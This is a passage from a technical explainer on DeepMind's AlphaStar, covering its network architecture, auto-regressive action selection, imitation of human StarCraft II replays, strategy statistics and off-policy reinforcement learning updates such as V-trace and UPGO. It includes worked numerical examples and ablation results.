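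Vinyals and colleagues built a separate part of the network for each kind of data, because a list, a map and a few numbers have little in common. Yekun's technical notes, *Deciphering AlphaStar on StarCraft II* (2019), give the sizes of these parts.

A transformer, a type of network that applies self-attention repeatedly, processes the list of units. Zambaldi and colleagues had tried self-attention on the mini-games, but their agent compared cells of a condensed screen, whereas AlphaStar's transformer compares the units themselves. The description of a Stalker can therefore include four Zealots closing in on it, wherever the Zealots are on the list. Self-attention works with lists of any length, which suits a game in which units constantly appear and die. The transformer outputs 256 numbers for each unit, and averaging these over all units gives a summary of the list.

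The map goes to a residual network, or ResNet, a common design for processing images. The network slides small filters over the grid to detect local patterns such as the edge of a cliff. Each block adds a correction F(x) to its input x, which makes a network with many layers easier to train. The network shrinks the grid from 128 by 128 cells to 16 by 16, then condenses the result into another summary of 256 numbers.

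The unit list gives each unit's position only as coordinates, without the surrounding terrain, while the map layers show who owns the units in a place but little about what they are. Scatter connections, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced for AlphaStar, combine the two. The network compresses each unit's description to 32 numbers, writes them into an empty grid at the cell where the unit stands, and stacks this grid on the map layers, such as height and visibility. The ResNet can then process the terrain at the foot of a ramp together with a description of the wounded Stalker standing there.

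A small ordinary network handles the scalar data. The three summaries then go together into the core, a long short-term memory network or LSTM, which maintains the agent's memory between steps. In its standard form, an LSTM updates its memory c like this:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ ĉₜ

The network computes fₜ, iₜ and the new content ĉₜ from the current input and its previous output, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The network keeps the old memory where fₜ is close to 1 and writes new content where iₜ is close to 1, so what a scout saw in the third minute can still influence a decision in the eighth. According to Yekun, AlphaStar's core has three layers of 384 cells. Each cell stores two numbers, so the agent stores its whole memory of the game so far in about 2,300 numbers.

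The complete network has 139 million parameters, but AlphaStar uses only 55 million of them during play. Most of the rest presumably belong to the value functions, which it needs only for learning. With 55 million parameters, one agent could run on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

David Choi, who worked on the interface at DeepMind, wrote in a 2020 thesis that the network has no components specific to StarCraft. That is fair for the transformer, the ResNet and the LSTM, which researchers use for many other problems. But the inputs do contain knowledge of the game, because people chose to include weapon cooldowns and the number of workers at each base. The 2017 agents received much less information.

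### Splitting an order into a series of choices

An order in AlphaStar's interface has five main parts:

- **Action type.** What to do, out of several hundred possibilities such as moving, attacking, training a unit or moving the camera.
- **Delay.** How many game updates to wait before observing and acting again.
- **Queueing.** Whether to carry out the order at once or after earlier orders.
- **Selected units.** Which of the agent's units should carry it out.
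- **Target.** Another unit, or a point on a grid of 256 by 256 positions.

Another field can repeat an order several times. Not every order uses every field; moving the camera, for example, involves no selected units.

The network chooses these parts one after another, and each choice depends on the ones before it. This is an auto-regressive policy. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole order is a product:

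π(a | s, z) = π(type | s, z) · π(delay | type, s, z) · π(queue | type, delay, s, z) · π(units | type, delay, queue, s, z) · π(target | type, delay, queue, units, s, z)

AlphaStar chooses each part of an action given the parts already chosen, as a language model chooses each word given the words before it. Its network keeps track of the earlier choices in a list of 1,024 numbers. After choosing the action type, it adds an encoding of that type to these numbers. The next part of the network uses the updated list to make its own choice, adds an encoding of that choice, and so on.

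For example, a Protoss agent might need a Pylon, a cheap building that raises the limit on the size of its army. A worker, called a Probe, has to build it somewhere on the map. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Part of the order | Options | Choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action type | Several hundred types | Build a Pylon | 0.30 |
| Delay | Number of game updates | 8 updates, about 0.36 seconds | 0.10 |
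| Queueing | Yes or no | No | 0.95 |
| Selected units | Units on the list | One Probe near the site | 0.40 |
| Target | 65,536 points | Point (140, 92) | 0.05 |

The probability of this exact order is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.00057. It is low because the agent could have chosen many nearly identical orders, such as the same Pylon one position to the left or a different Probe. AlphaStar can give this order in one action if the camera already covers the site, while PySC2 requires two, one to select the Probe and another to place the building.

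Learning is also simpler because the action's probability is a product. The actor-critic update uses the logarithm of that probability, which turns the product into a sum, so the correction to the network is the sum of five corrections, one for each choice. Imitating human games works the same way, with a separate measure of error for each part of the order.

The 2017 reinforcement learning agents chose the parts of an action independently, which makes certain sensible policies impossible. Suppose an agent should either attack the enemy base or build a Pylon at home, with equal probability. If it picks the type and the place independently, a quarter of its orders will be Pylons in the enemy base and another quarter will be attacks on its own base. The chain rule avoids this because the network chooses the type first, then chooses a place that depends on the type. The rule is also exact, because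 any set of probabilities over complete orders can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, with the parts of the order taken in any sequence.

The delay lets AlphaStar give several orders in quick succession during a fight and then wait, whereas the agents of 2017 acted once every 8 updates. A separate filter limits how many orders it can give in any five seconds. The delay also shortens the sequences used in training. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) work with an improved version of the network. They keep only the moments when the player acted and record the number of updates in between as the delay. This cuts an average game in their data, which lasts about 11 minutes, from 15,000 updates to about 1,250 steps.

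### Why 10²⁶ possible orders are manageable

AlphaStar has 10²⁶ possible actions per step, compared with 10⁸ in SC2LE's point-and-click interface, mostly because each AlphaStar action includes the choice of which units to command. A player with 60 units can form 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, different groups. The player can send each group to any of the 65,536 points, which gives about 7.6 × 10²² possible orders, and the choices of order type and delay multiply that number further. SC2LE spreads the same decision over several steps with fewer options each.

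A network that assigned a separate probability to each complete order would need 10²⁶ outputs, which is impossible. AlphaStar's network uses the chain rule to choose each part of an order in turn, so the numbers of options add up instead of multiplying. To place the Pylon, it compares several hundred action types, then a limited number of delays, two queueing options, the entries of the unit list, and finally 65,536 points. Choosing 64 units one at a time takes at most 64 × 512 = 32,768 comparisons. An order needs at most about 100,000 outputs in total.

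The chain rule makes it feasible to represent and sample orders, but it doesn't identify the good ones, so an untrained network would still spread its choices over an enormous number of useless orders.

### Selecting units with a pointer network

An ordinary network has a fixed set of outputs, such as one for each type of action. This doesn't suit selecting from a list of units, because the list keeps changing in length and its fifth entry may be a Probe now and a Stalker a minute later. AlphaStar instead selects units with a pointer network, which chooses among the entries of its input list. Vinyals had developed this design with two co-authors in 2015.

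The network computes a key kᵢ for each unit i, a list of 32 numbers based on the transformer's description of that unit. From the choices made so far it computes a query qₙ, also 32 numbers long, for the n-th unit to be selected. The probability of picking unit i is

P(uₙ = i) = softmaxᵢ(qₙ · kᵢ)

The network matches queries with keys as in self-attention. It picks up to 64 units one at a time, computing a new query after each pick, so each choice depends on the ones before.

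If three of ten Stalkers in a fight have almost no shields left, AlphaStar can select those three, one after another, and order them to step back together while the other seven keep firing. An agent using SC2LE's interface would have to drag a box, which would probably catch healthy Stalkers too, or click on the damaged ones one at a time.

If the target is a unit, the network picks it with a single step of the same kind. If the target is a point, the network enlarges the condensed map through four layers, each doubling the grid's width and height, from 16 by 16 to 256 by 256. It reuses intermediate results from the ResNet to preserve fine details of the terrain. It then rules out points where the chosen type of order is impossible.

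When AlphaStar plays, it draws each choice at random according to these probabilities, after adjusting them to favour the likelier options. The adjustment replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), where T is called the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A lower temperature makes play less random. According to Yekun, AlphaStar uses a temperature of 0.8 for the action type and the units and 0.3 for the target point. If two options have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.8 raises the chance of the likelier one to 85%, and 0.3 raises it to 99%. Mathieu and colleagues measured the effect on agents that had learned only by imitation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.8 raised the win rate against the strongest built-in opponent that plays by the rules from 84% to 88%.

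### What each part of the network contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the design with ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time. They trained Protoss agents only by imitating human games and had them play the built-in Elite bot, which DeepMind rates at around human Gold league level. They started with a baseline network and added four components in turn, so each row of the table includes the components in the rows above it.

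| Network | Win rate against the Elite bot |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% |
| + Action delays | 7% |
| + Pointer network | 36% |
| + Transformer | 71% |
| + Scatter connections | 87% |

The pointer network and the transformer brought the largest gains, of 29 and 35 percentage points. Scatter connections added 16 points, which cut the share of games the agent failed to win by more than half, from 29% to 13%. All these agents learned by imitation, so the difference between never winning and winning most games came from the network's design alone.

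The size of each gain depends on the order in which the team added the components. For example, the pointer network picks units by their descriptions, so it might have helped more if the team had added the transformer first. Vinyals and colleagues did not remove each component separately from the finished network, so the table does not show which one mattered most. The test is also narrow, since the Elite bot follows a script and plays far below professional level. The team nevertheless chose and tuned the components by how well they worked in imitation learning, assuming that a network good at imitation would also be good at reinforcement learning. These experiments needed much less computation than full training runs.

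In a related experiment, an agent trained by imitation with the camera restriction won 87% of its games against the Elite bot, and one without the restriction won 96%.

The LSTM is missing from the table, and later evidence raises doubts about how much it contributed. Mathieu and colleagues used their improved version of the network to train agents by imitation, with different kinds of memory or none. Against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat, the agent with an LSTM won 70% of its games and the agent with no memory won 84%. An agent with a transformer won 85%, or 89% after twice as much training. The agent with no memory did not improve with further training.

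This result is surprising because so much of the game is hidden. Part of the explanation may be that the list of units already keeps some past information, since enemy buildings stay on it as snapshots after the fog covers them. The opponent also matters, because a scripted bot rarely does anything that an agent must have scouted minutes earlier to survive, whereas a professional may. Mathieu and colleagues also found that the memoryless agent won more games than the LSTM agent but was worse at predicting what people did next, so memory did provide useful information about human play. They tested the memoryless agent only in imitation learning, and an agent that later learns from millions of games against varied opponents may have more use for memory.

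They also tried smaller networks. Halving the width (how many numbers each layer computes) lowered the win rate from 83% to 76%, while halving the number of layers lowered it only to 82%. They trained one network per setting because of the cost, so a one-point difference means little.

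## What AlphaStar learned from human games

AlphaStar's network can represent any order in the game, but an untrained copy would choose orders almost at random. For the Nature version, the team first trained the network to imitate human players. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the team also rewarded agents for following strategies from human games and penalised them for departing from human play.

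### Imitating ladder players

For the first stage, Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 replays from Blizzard's ladder, played on versions 4.8.2 to 4.8.6 of the game by players rated above 3,500. The imitation experiments of 2017 had also included weak players. If games lasted about 11 minutes on average, as in the similar collection that Mathieu and colleagues assembled later, these replays contain about 20 years of play. Mathieu and colleagues estimate that about 20 million replays are public, of which nearly 5 million come from the versions they used.

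The team trained one policy per race, always with the same network design. At each step, the network receives the situation the player faced and outputs probabilities for every part of an order. Training compares these with the player's actual order by means of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σₓ p(x) · log(p(x) / q(x))

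Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of option x in the two sets. The divergence is 0 when the sets are identical and large when an option common under p has a tiny probability under q. For a recorded human choice, p is 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, so the formula reduces to −log q, where q is the probability the network gave to the chosen option. If the network gave 30% to the action type the player chose, the error is 1.20, and at 60% it is 0.51.

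Suppose a person had given exactly the Pylon order from the previous section. With the invented probabilities used there, the errors are 1.20 for the action type, 2.30 for the delay, 0.05 for queueing, 0.92 for the choice of Probe and 3.00 for the target point, or 7.47 in total. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total error over all the recorded orders. The target point will always contribute a lot, because people put Pylons in many equally good places.

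A second round of training, called fine-tuning, used 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, which is close to the average rating of the professional player TLO. In games of Protoss against Protoss, the network had beaten the Elite bot 87% of the time before this second round, and afterwards it won 96%. Selecting won games gives an agent a little information about which habits win, which ordinary imitation does not. The fine-tuned agents could build every unit in the game and varied their play from one game to the next. Their average ladder rating was about 3,700, above 84% of players but far below the players in the fine-tuning games.

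### Why imitation held up over a long game

The January version had already shown that imitation could produce a competent player. DeepMind (2019) reported that its imitation-only agent beat the Elite bot in 95% of games. Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher, wrote in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (2019) that he had not expected imitation to work at all in a game this long.

An imitating agent's errors compound. A small mistake puts it in a situation that people rarely get into, so it has fewer examples to go by and is more likely to make another mistake. After enough of these, it is far from anything in the recordings. If the average error per step is ε and the game has T steps, the total error can grow in proportion to T²ε in the worst case, so doubling the length of a game can quadruple the total error.

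Irpan guesses that the variety of the human players helped. Researchers often fix compounding errors by letting the learner play, recording the situations it gets into and asking an expert what to do there. A huge set of games by players of different abilities may have part of the same effect, since it contains many positions that follow a mistake, along with somebody's attempt to recover. Irpan saw something similar in his own work, where robots learned to grasp objects better from data with a little random variation. He offered this explanation after the fact and did not test it on AlphaStar, but it fits the team's decision to use games from everyone rated above 3,500, only a small fraction of whom are professionals.

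### The strategy statistic z

Games that turn out very differently look almost the same in the first minutes. For example, a Protoss player about to attack with ground units and one about to build flying units may have identical bases. A network given only the current position can at best learn how often people choose each plan.

The strategy statistic z gives the network information about the player's plan. The team extracted it from a replay. It consists of a build order, which lists the first 20 buildings and units the player constructed, and cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, upgrades and effects present during the game. In the imitation stage, the network received the z of the game it was copying, so it learned to associate each z with the matching play. The team blanked out z in 10% of cases, which also taught the network to play without it.

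During reinforcement learning, the team drew a z at random from the human data and rewarded the main agents for following it. Researchers call these extra rewards pseudo-rewards because they do not depend on who wins. To measure how closely an agent followed z, the team used a different distance for each component.

For the build order it used the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one list into another. Take a shortened order of six items, ignoring workers:

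- **Human game:** Pylon, Gateway, Assimilator, Nexus, Cybernetics Core, Pylon
- **AlphaStar:** Pylon, Gateway, Nexus, Cybernetics Core, Pylon, Zealot

AlphaStar skipped the Assimilator, the building that collects gas, and made a Zealot at the end. Deleting one item and adding another turns the first list into the second, so the edit distance is 2. Comparing the lists position by position would give four mismatches, because everything after the missing Assimilator moves up one place, whereas edit distance counts the omission only once.

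For the cumulative statistics, the team used the Hamming distance, the number of places in which two lists of equal length differ. It depends only on whether something appeared, not on when or in what order.

| Present during the game? | Human game | AlphaStar | Differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Oracle | Yes | No | Yes |
| Void Ray | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dark Templar | No | Yes | Yes |
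| Carrier | No | No | No |

The Hamming distance in this invented example is also 2. A larger distance means a lower pseudo-reward. In the simplest version, the pseudo-reward would be the negative of the distance, here −2 for each component.

Each type of pseudo-reward is active with a probability of 25% and is otherwise zero. If the draws for the build order and the cumulative statistics are independent, both are inactive about 56% of the time. The agent therefore learns to follow human plans, but not regardless of the consequences. Each pseudo-reward also has its own value function, which keeps the estimate of whether the agent will win separate from the estimate of how closely it will match the plan.

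In some training games the agent received no z and chose its own strategy. The team used this unconditional mode on the ladder, so AlphaStar had no human opening to follow when it played people there.

### Why trial and error would not find air play

Vinyals and colleagues use flying units to illustrate the need for human data. Suppose a Protoss agent has learned to fight well with ground units, then tries building a Stargate, which produces most Protoss aircraft. The Stargate takes many resources, so the agent's army is smaller for a while, and the agent has no practice in flying the aircraft. It loses more often, and the actor-critic update makes it less likely to build a Stargate next time. To discover that aircraft can be worth building, the agent would have to build them and control them well over thousands of steps, all by chance, before its results improved.

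DeepMind argues more broadly that some strategies are easier to improve than others. An agent that learns only from results concentrates on the easier ones, and the others then seem even weaker because the agent has stopped practising them.

Starting from the imitating network solves part of this problem, since that network can already build aircraft and fly them to some extent. But reinforcement learning could soon erase the skill, so the team kept a copy of the supervised policy and penalised the agent throughout training whenever its probabilities differed from the copy's. DeepMind calls this a form of distillation, in which one network learns to match the output of another. The usual penalty in distillation is the KL divergence D(π_sup ‖ π), where π_sup is the supervised policy and π is the agent's current one.

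For example, suppose the supervised policy gives a 5% chance to a Stargate and 95% to a building for ground units. If the agent raises the Stargate's probability to 10%, the penalty is about 0.02. If it lowers the probability to 0.1%, the penalty is about 0.15, and it keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. The penalty therefore lets the agent change how often it chooses each option but discourages it from abandoning one that people use. The agent can still abandon an option if that wins enough extra games, because training weighs the penalty against match results.

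The strategy statistic, z, also encourages the agent to practice. If the z for a game includes Void Rays, a type of Protoss aircraft, the agent can earn a reward for building them even if it loses, which gives it a reason to keep using them until it uses them well.

AlphaStar can select its own units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent does not seem to exploit this ability, which they also credit to what it learned from human data. Their evidence is a statement by TLO, a co-author of the paper, that the games felt fair.

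### How much the human data contributed

The team measured the value of human data in an ablation. Each of the last two variants in the table includes everything in the row above it.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| + KL penalty | 1,400 |
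| + Strategy statistic z | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never does anything rates 0, the easiest built-in bot 418, and the Elite bot 603. After reinforcement learning without human data, the agent was still weaker than the easiest bot, even though its network was much better than those of the 2017 learning agents, which had also failed to beat that bot.

Reinforcement learning from the imitating network added only 84 Elo points when the team did nothing else to preserve human play. The KL penalty added another 380 points, and z added a further 140. By the Nature paper's formula for Elo ratings, a 380-point lead means winning about 72% of games, and a 140-point lead about 59%. The approximation printed beside the formula gives about 83% and 64%. Most of the improvement over plain imitation therefore came from continuing to use human data during reinforcement learning.

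However, these experiments were much smaller than the full training run. They covered one map and one match-up, Protoss against Protoss, and had no exploiter agents. Each run stopped after 10¹⁰ steps, which takes one learner a little over two days at about 50,000 steps a second. The full agents trained for 44 days. An agent without human data might have improved a great deal with that much time, but the Nature paper reports no full-length run without human data. The team behind Pluto, a later agent, did train one without human games.

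The opponents in this test also derived from human play. They included 17 agents that the team had trained, by fixing z, to play hand-picked strategies such as early flying units, and 40 early agents from the League. An agent with an unusual style might do better or worse against other opponents. This hardly affects the score of 149, but it makes the 140 points for z less certain, because agents trained with z practise the same kind of strategies that many of the test opponents used.

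### The dispute over dependence on human data

DeepMind's October 2019 announcement describes AlphaStar as the product of general-purpose techniques and calls the results strong evidence that such techniques can scale to complex environments. In the Nature paper, Vinyals and colleagues write that imitation needs many human demonstrations, so the method applies only where these exist. The idea of steering exploration with a summary such as z is not specific to StarCraft, but they write that deciding what to put in it "required domain knowledge", in this case that openings and unit types define a StarCraft strategy. Applying the method to warehouse robots would require a large archive of skilled operators at work and a comparable idea of what distinguishes one way of running a warehouse from another.

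The most detailed criticism comes from Ruo-Ze Liu, who had worked on a small-scale copy of AlphaStar. Liu (2021), in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, contrasts AlphaStar with DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo used human games to train its initial policy, while the later AlphaGo Zero used none and became stronger. AlphaStar used them for the initial policy, for z and for the penalty. Liu also counts the hand-written rules about which types of unit can carry out which actions as built-in human knowledge. In Liu's view, z makes the method less general and encourages the agent to copy people instead of exploring new tactics, while the penalty stabilises training but limits exploration. Liu concludes that DeepMind solved an easier problem than the one SC2LE had posed, and that a huge gap remains between learning from replays and learning from scratch.

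The ablation counts against part of Liu's critique. If the penalty for departing from human play mainly prevented useful exploration, removing it should have helped, but the agent without it was 380 points weaker. Over two days of training, at least, staying close to human play left the agent with more good options than it would have found alone. The experiments do not test whether the same constraint holds the agent back after 44 days. *Revisiting of AlphaStar*, the later journal version of the critique, still describes the reasons for AlphaStar's success as unclear, although the ablation at least partly explains the role of human data. Liu's point about generality is harder to rebut, and Vinyals and colleagues largely accept it.

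Irpan defends the use of human games. He sees little reason to give up a good starting policy unless doing without it is the research challenge itself, and he notes that AlphaGo, which learned from human games, came before AlphaGo Zero, which needed none. By that standard AlphaStar was a reasonable first step, but the analogy with Go doesn't guarantee that a version without human games will follow. AlphaGo Zero could look ahead on an exact copy of the board, which gave it better moves to learn from than its own policy proposed. That method does not transfer directly to StarCraft II, and human games arguably fill part of the gap. In a LessWrong discussion of AlphaStar, one participant argued that search let the Go program learn from many games it had only simulated. Another thought search only made learning faster than plain self-play, perhaps by a factor of ten.

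The 2020 paper *AI and Wargaming* notes that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level only with human demonstrations, which can bias an agent towards human-like play. The games give mixed evidence of such a bias. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who advised the team, described AlphaStar as having "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". The LessWrong essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* says that the agents control their units superbly and have a few solid plans for each race, but that little in the replays is creative or responds to the opponent's strategy.

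Counts from the ladder replays also show that AlphaStar used a narrow range of units and strategies. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes a reimplementation of AlphaStar, reports that the Zerg agent built only Roaches, Zerglings, Ravagers and Queens against other Zerg players. Liu found that the Zerg agent first added a second base and then attacked with Ravagers in 93.3% of its games. Copying people probably did not cause this, since the agents trained only by imitation could build everything and varied their play. Liu attributes the narrow range to how AlphaStar chose its training opponents.

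At least one of AlphaStar's habits went against professional practice. It made more workers than its bases could use, apparently to make up for any lost in raids. At the end of 2020, a participant in the LessWrong discussion looked back over about 1,000 games in the GSL, a professional league, and knew of none in which a player had copied the habit for that purpose.

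## How AlphaStar learned from wins and losses

AlphaStar reached an average ladder rating of about 3,700 by imitating people, and its final rating through reinforcement learning on games between agents. This training used the actor-critic scheme, which compares the return G with the value estimate V(s). The return measures how the game went after an action, and in the simplest version it is the final result. For the Nature version, Vinyals and colleagues computed returns in three ways, two for training the policy and one for training the value function.

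### A reward at the end of the game

The main reward is the final result, +1, 0 or −1, and the pseudo-rewards for following a human strategy come on top of it.

Unlike the A3C agents of 2017, AlphaStar did not discount later rewards. Over 1,250 steps, about the average in the data that Mathieu and colleagues later used, a discount factor of 0.999 per step would reduce the value of a win from 1 to 0.29 at the start of the game, and a factor of 0.99 would reduce it to almost nothing. A discount also makes a quick win worth more than a slow one and a late defeat better than an early one, although game length makes no difference on the ladder. Without a discount, the value function estimates the expected result of the game.

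### Training on games that an older policy played

Each agent in training plays 16,000 matches at once on machines called actors. The actors send sequences of observations, actions and rewards to a central learner, which adjusts the agent's parameters. DeepMind developed this design in 2018. *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that it processed 250,000 frames a second, more than 30 times as many as A3C on a single machine.

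The drawback of this speed is that the policy that chose an action is no longer quite the one the learner is training. AlphaStar's actors fetch new parameters every 10 seconds. In that time the learner processes about half a million steps, and it uses every sequence twice. Researchers call learning from another policy's games off-policy learning.

Here is how it can go wrong. Say the older policy attacked in 40% of situations of a certain kind, and the current policy would do so in 10%. The stored games then contain four times as many attacks as the current policy would make. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which multiplies each example by the ratio of the two probabilities, here 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. With μ for the older policy, π for the current one and x(a) for any quantity that depends on the action, the ratio makes the averages agree:

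Σₐ μ(a) · (π(a) / μ(a)) · x(a) = Σₐ π(a) · x(a)

A return depends on every action that follows, so correcting it fully means multiplying the ratios for all those steps. If the ratio is 2 at each of ten steps, the product is 1,024, and one stored game counts more than a thousand games with a weight of 1. If the ratio is one half at each step, the product is about 0.001, and the game hardly counts.

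AlphaStar's actions make these products worse. The probability of an order is a product over its parts, so if the probability of each of five parts falls by 20%, the probability of the whole order falls by 67%. Many of these changes also make no difference to the game. If the policy shifts towards placing a Pylon one position further left, the old order becomes much less likely, although both Pylons do the same job. Vinyals and colleagues found existing corrections inefficient because distinct actions can lead to similar or even identical behaviour.

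### V-trace for the policy

V-trace, the correction that Espeholt and colleagues introduced with IMPALA, limits the damage by clipping the ratios. It starts from the surprise at each step, which is how far the reward and the next value estimate together differ from the current estimate:

δₜ = ρₜ · (rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))

The corrected return adds up the surprises that follow:

vₜ = V(sₜ) + δₜ + cₜ · δₜ₊₁ + cₜ · cₜ₊₁ · δₜ₊₂ + …

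Both ρₜ and cₜ are the ratio π(aₜ | sₜ) / μ(aₜ | sₜ), cut down to a chosen maximum if it is larger. With a maximum of 1, no product can explode. The general formula also contains a discount, which drops out for AlphaStar. If a stored sequence stops before the game ends, the last value estimate replaces the unknown rest. The policy update is then

Δθ ∝ ρₜ · (rₜ + vₜ₊₁ − V(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

In a hypothetical game that the agent wins, its value estimates for the last four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The surprises, before any correction, are 0.2, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.8. If the two policies match, every ratio is 1 and the return for the first step is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.8 = 1, the actual result. If every ratio is one half, the return is only 0.26. The win then has almost no influence on the first step, because the last surprise is multiplied by all four ratios, which reduces it to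 a sixteenth of its size. Researchers call this effect trace cutting.

The two clipped ratios have different effects in IMPALA, where V-trace also trains the value function. The maximum for c affects only how fast the estimates settle, while the maximum for ρ makes them settle on the value of a policy somewhere between the old one and the new one. If the old policy chose between two actions with probabilities of 80% and 20% and the new one gives each 50%, a maximum of 1 for ρ leads to the value of a policy that chooses them about 71% and 29% of the time. Clipping therefore introduces a small systematic error but greatly reduces noise.

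Clipping does not change ratios far below 1, which are the ones AlphaStar's many-part orders produce. To reduce the problem, Vinyals and colleagues treated the action type, the delay and all the other arguments as three independent groups and updated each separately. In the Pylon order from the section on the network, the target point had a probability of 0.05. If the current policy gives that point only 0.01 and has not changed otherwise, the ratio for the whole order is 0.2. After three such orders, the weight on anything later is 0.2³, or 0.008. With separate corrections, the low ratio affects only the group that contains the target point. The ratios for the action type and the delay remain 1, so the agent can still learn from the final result whether building a Pylon at that moment was a good idea.

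The assumption of independence is not strictly true, because the network's choice of target point depends on the action type. If the current policy would put the Pylon in a very different place, the stored game is a poor guide to what would happen after building it there, and the separate correction for the action type ignores this. The team accepted that error to keep the link between early decisions and the result of the game.

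*Generalising Discrete Action Spaces with Conditional Action Trees* (2021) also computes a separate clipped ratio for each part of a structured action. Mathieu and colleagues, who trained agents on stored human games, applied the actor-critic update only to the action type and the delay. They left the other arguments to the policy learned by imitation and describe this as a simplification.

### TD(λ) for the value function

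The value function learns to predict results from the same stored games, but without any correction for the older policy. Its method, TD(λ), is much older than V-trace. The target for each estimate is

Gₜ = rₜ + (1 − λ) · V(sₜ₊₁) + λ · Gₜ₊₁

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 the target is the value estimate one step later, which is steady but only as good as that estimate. With λ = 1 it is the actual result, which contains no estimation error but a great deal of luck. Values in between average over returns of every length. *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that such averages vary less than a return of a single fixed length, if both reduce errors in the estimates equally fast.

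In the four-step game, λ = 0.8 gives targets of 0.68, 0.77, 0.84 and 1. All four are well above the current estimates, so training raises the value function's estimate for every step, most of all for the last.

Espeholt and colleagues show that V-trace, extended with λ, becomes TD(λ) when the policy that played the games matches the current one. Using TD(λ) on older games therefore amounts to treating every ratio between the two policies as 1. The estimates then describe the policies that played the games, which are slightly older than the current one. Vinyals and colleagues accepted this bias because TD(λ) reduces variance, and because trace cutting would otherwise keep the result of the game from reaching the estimates. They kept the correction for the policy updates, where it made learning more stable.

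The lag is harmless only while it is short. Mathieu and colleagues trained an agent on a fixed collection of human games, with no new ones. When they judged actions with the learned policy's own value function, the agent's win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the play in the data. The win rate stayed high when they instead used a fixed value function for the human players. AlphaStar's errors have less opportunity to build up because its actors keep sending new games from a nearly current policy.

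### UPGO, the upgoing policy update

V-trace does not correct for an agent's later mistakes. If an agent launches a good attack and then loses the game through a blunder five minutes later, the return for the attack is −1, so the update makes good attacks less likely. This error averages out only over a very large number of games.

UPGO, which Vinyals and colleagues introduced for AlphaStar, is a second update of the policy that reduces this effect. They compare it to self-imitation learning, in which an agent repeats its own past decisions that went better than expected. The update has the same form as before, with a ratio clipped at 1:

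Δθ ∝ ρₜ · (Gₜ − V(sₜ)) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The return Gₜ now follows the actual game only as long as the next action is at least as good as average:

- Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁, if Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) ≥ V(sₜ₊₁)
- Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), otherwise

Q(s, a) is the expected result after taking action a in situation s. A network cannot easily learn this for 10²⁶ possible actions, so the team estimated it as rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁), the reward at that step plus the estimated value of the next situation. In effect, an action counts as good if the value estimate did not fall after it.

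The four-step game shows the rule at work. It is easiest to start at the end.

1. **Step 4.** The game ends with a win, so the return is 1.
2. **Step 3.** The next action, the fourth, led from a value of 0.2 to a win. It was better than average, so the return follows the game and is 1.
3. **Step 2.** The next action, the third, led from 0.5 down to 0.2. It was worse than average, so the value estimate at step 3 replaces the later return. The return is 0.5.
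4. **Step 1.** The next action, the second, led from 0.3 up to 0.5. The return follows the game as far as step 2 and is therefore also 0.5.

The table also gives the returns for the same four steps if the game ends in a loss.

| Step | Value estimate | Return after a win | Minus value | Return after a loss | Minus value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.4 | 0.5 | +0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
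| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | −1 | −1.2 |

The first two actions improved the position, and UPGO gives them the same credit whether the agent wins or loses. Neither the mistake at step 3 nor anything after it affects that credit.

In the won game, UPGO credits the third action with +0.5 even though the value fell after it. The test at each step concerns the next action, so the fall at step 3 shortens the returns of the earlier actions but not the third action's own return. That return depends on the fourth action, which was good. UPGO therefore does not filter out bad actions directly. If the third action really was bad, it should lead to losses more often than the value of 0.5 implies, and the updates from those games have to outweigh the credit from the wins.

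DI-engine, an open-source reinforcement learning library, computes UPGO in an equivalent way. Its *Source code for ding.rl_utils.upgo* treats the upgoing return as a TD(λ) return in which λ at each step is 1 if the next action was good and 0 if it was not. This gives the same four returns.

UPGO is optimistic because it removes the consequences of later mistakes, including ones the agent regularly makes after such an action. Its one-step test is also crude, because a value estimate can fall for reasons other than the agent's last action, such as a clever move by the opponent or a scout finding a hidden army. AlphaStar limits the optimism by using UPGO alongside V-trace. In the lost game, with matching policies, V-trace would assign −1.1 and −1.3 to the first two actions, while UPGO assigns +0.4 and +0.2.

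### A value function with the opponent's view

Both policy updates depend on good value estimates, which are hard to make from one player's view because of the fog of war. The 2017 network that predicted winners from a single player's view was right only 64% of the time. The team therefore also gave AlphaStar's value function the opponent's observations. The January version already had what DeepMind called a "centralised value baseline", a term that usually means a value function that uses information from more than one player.

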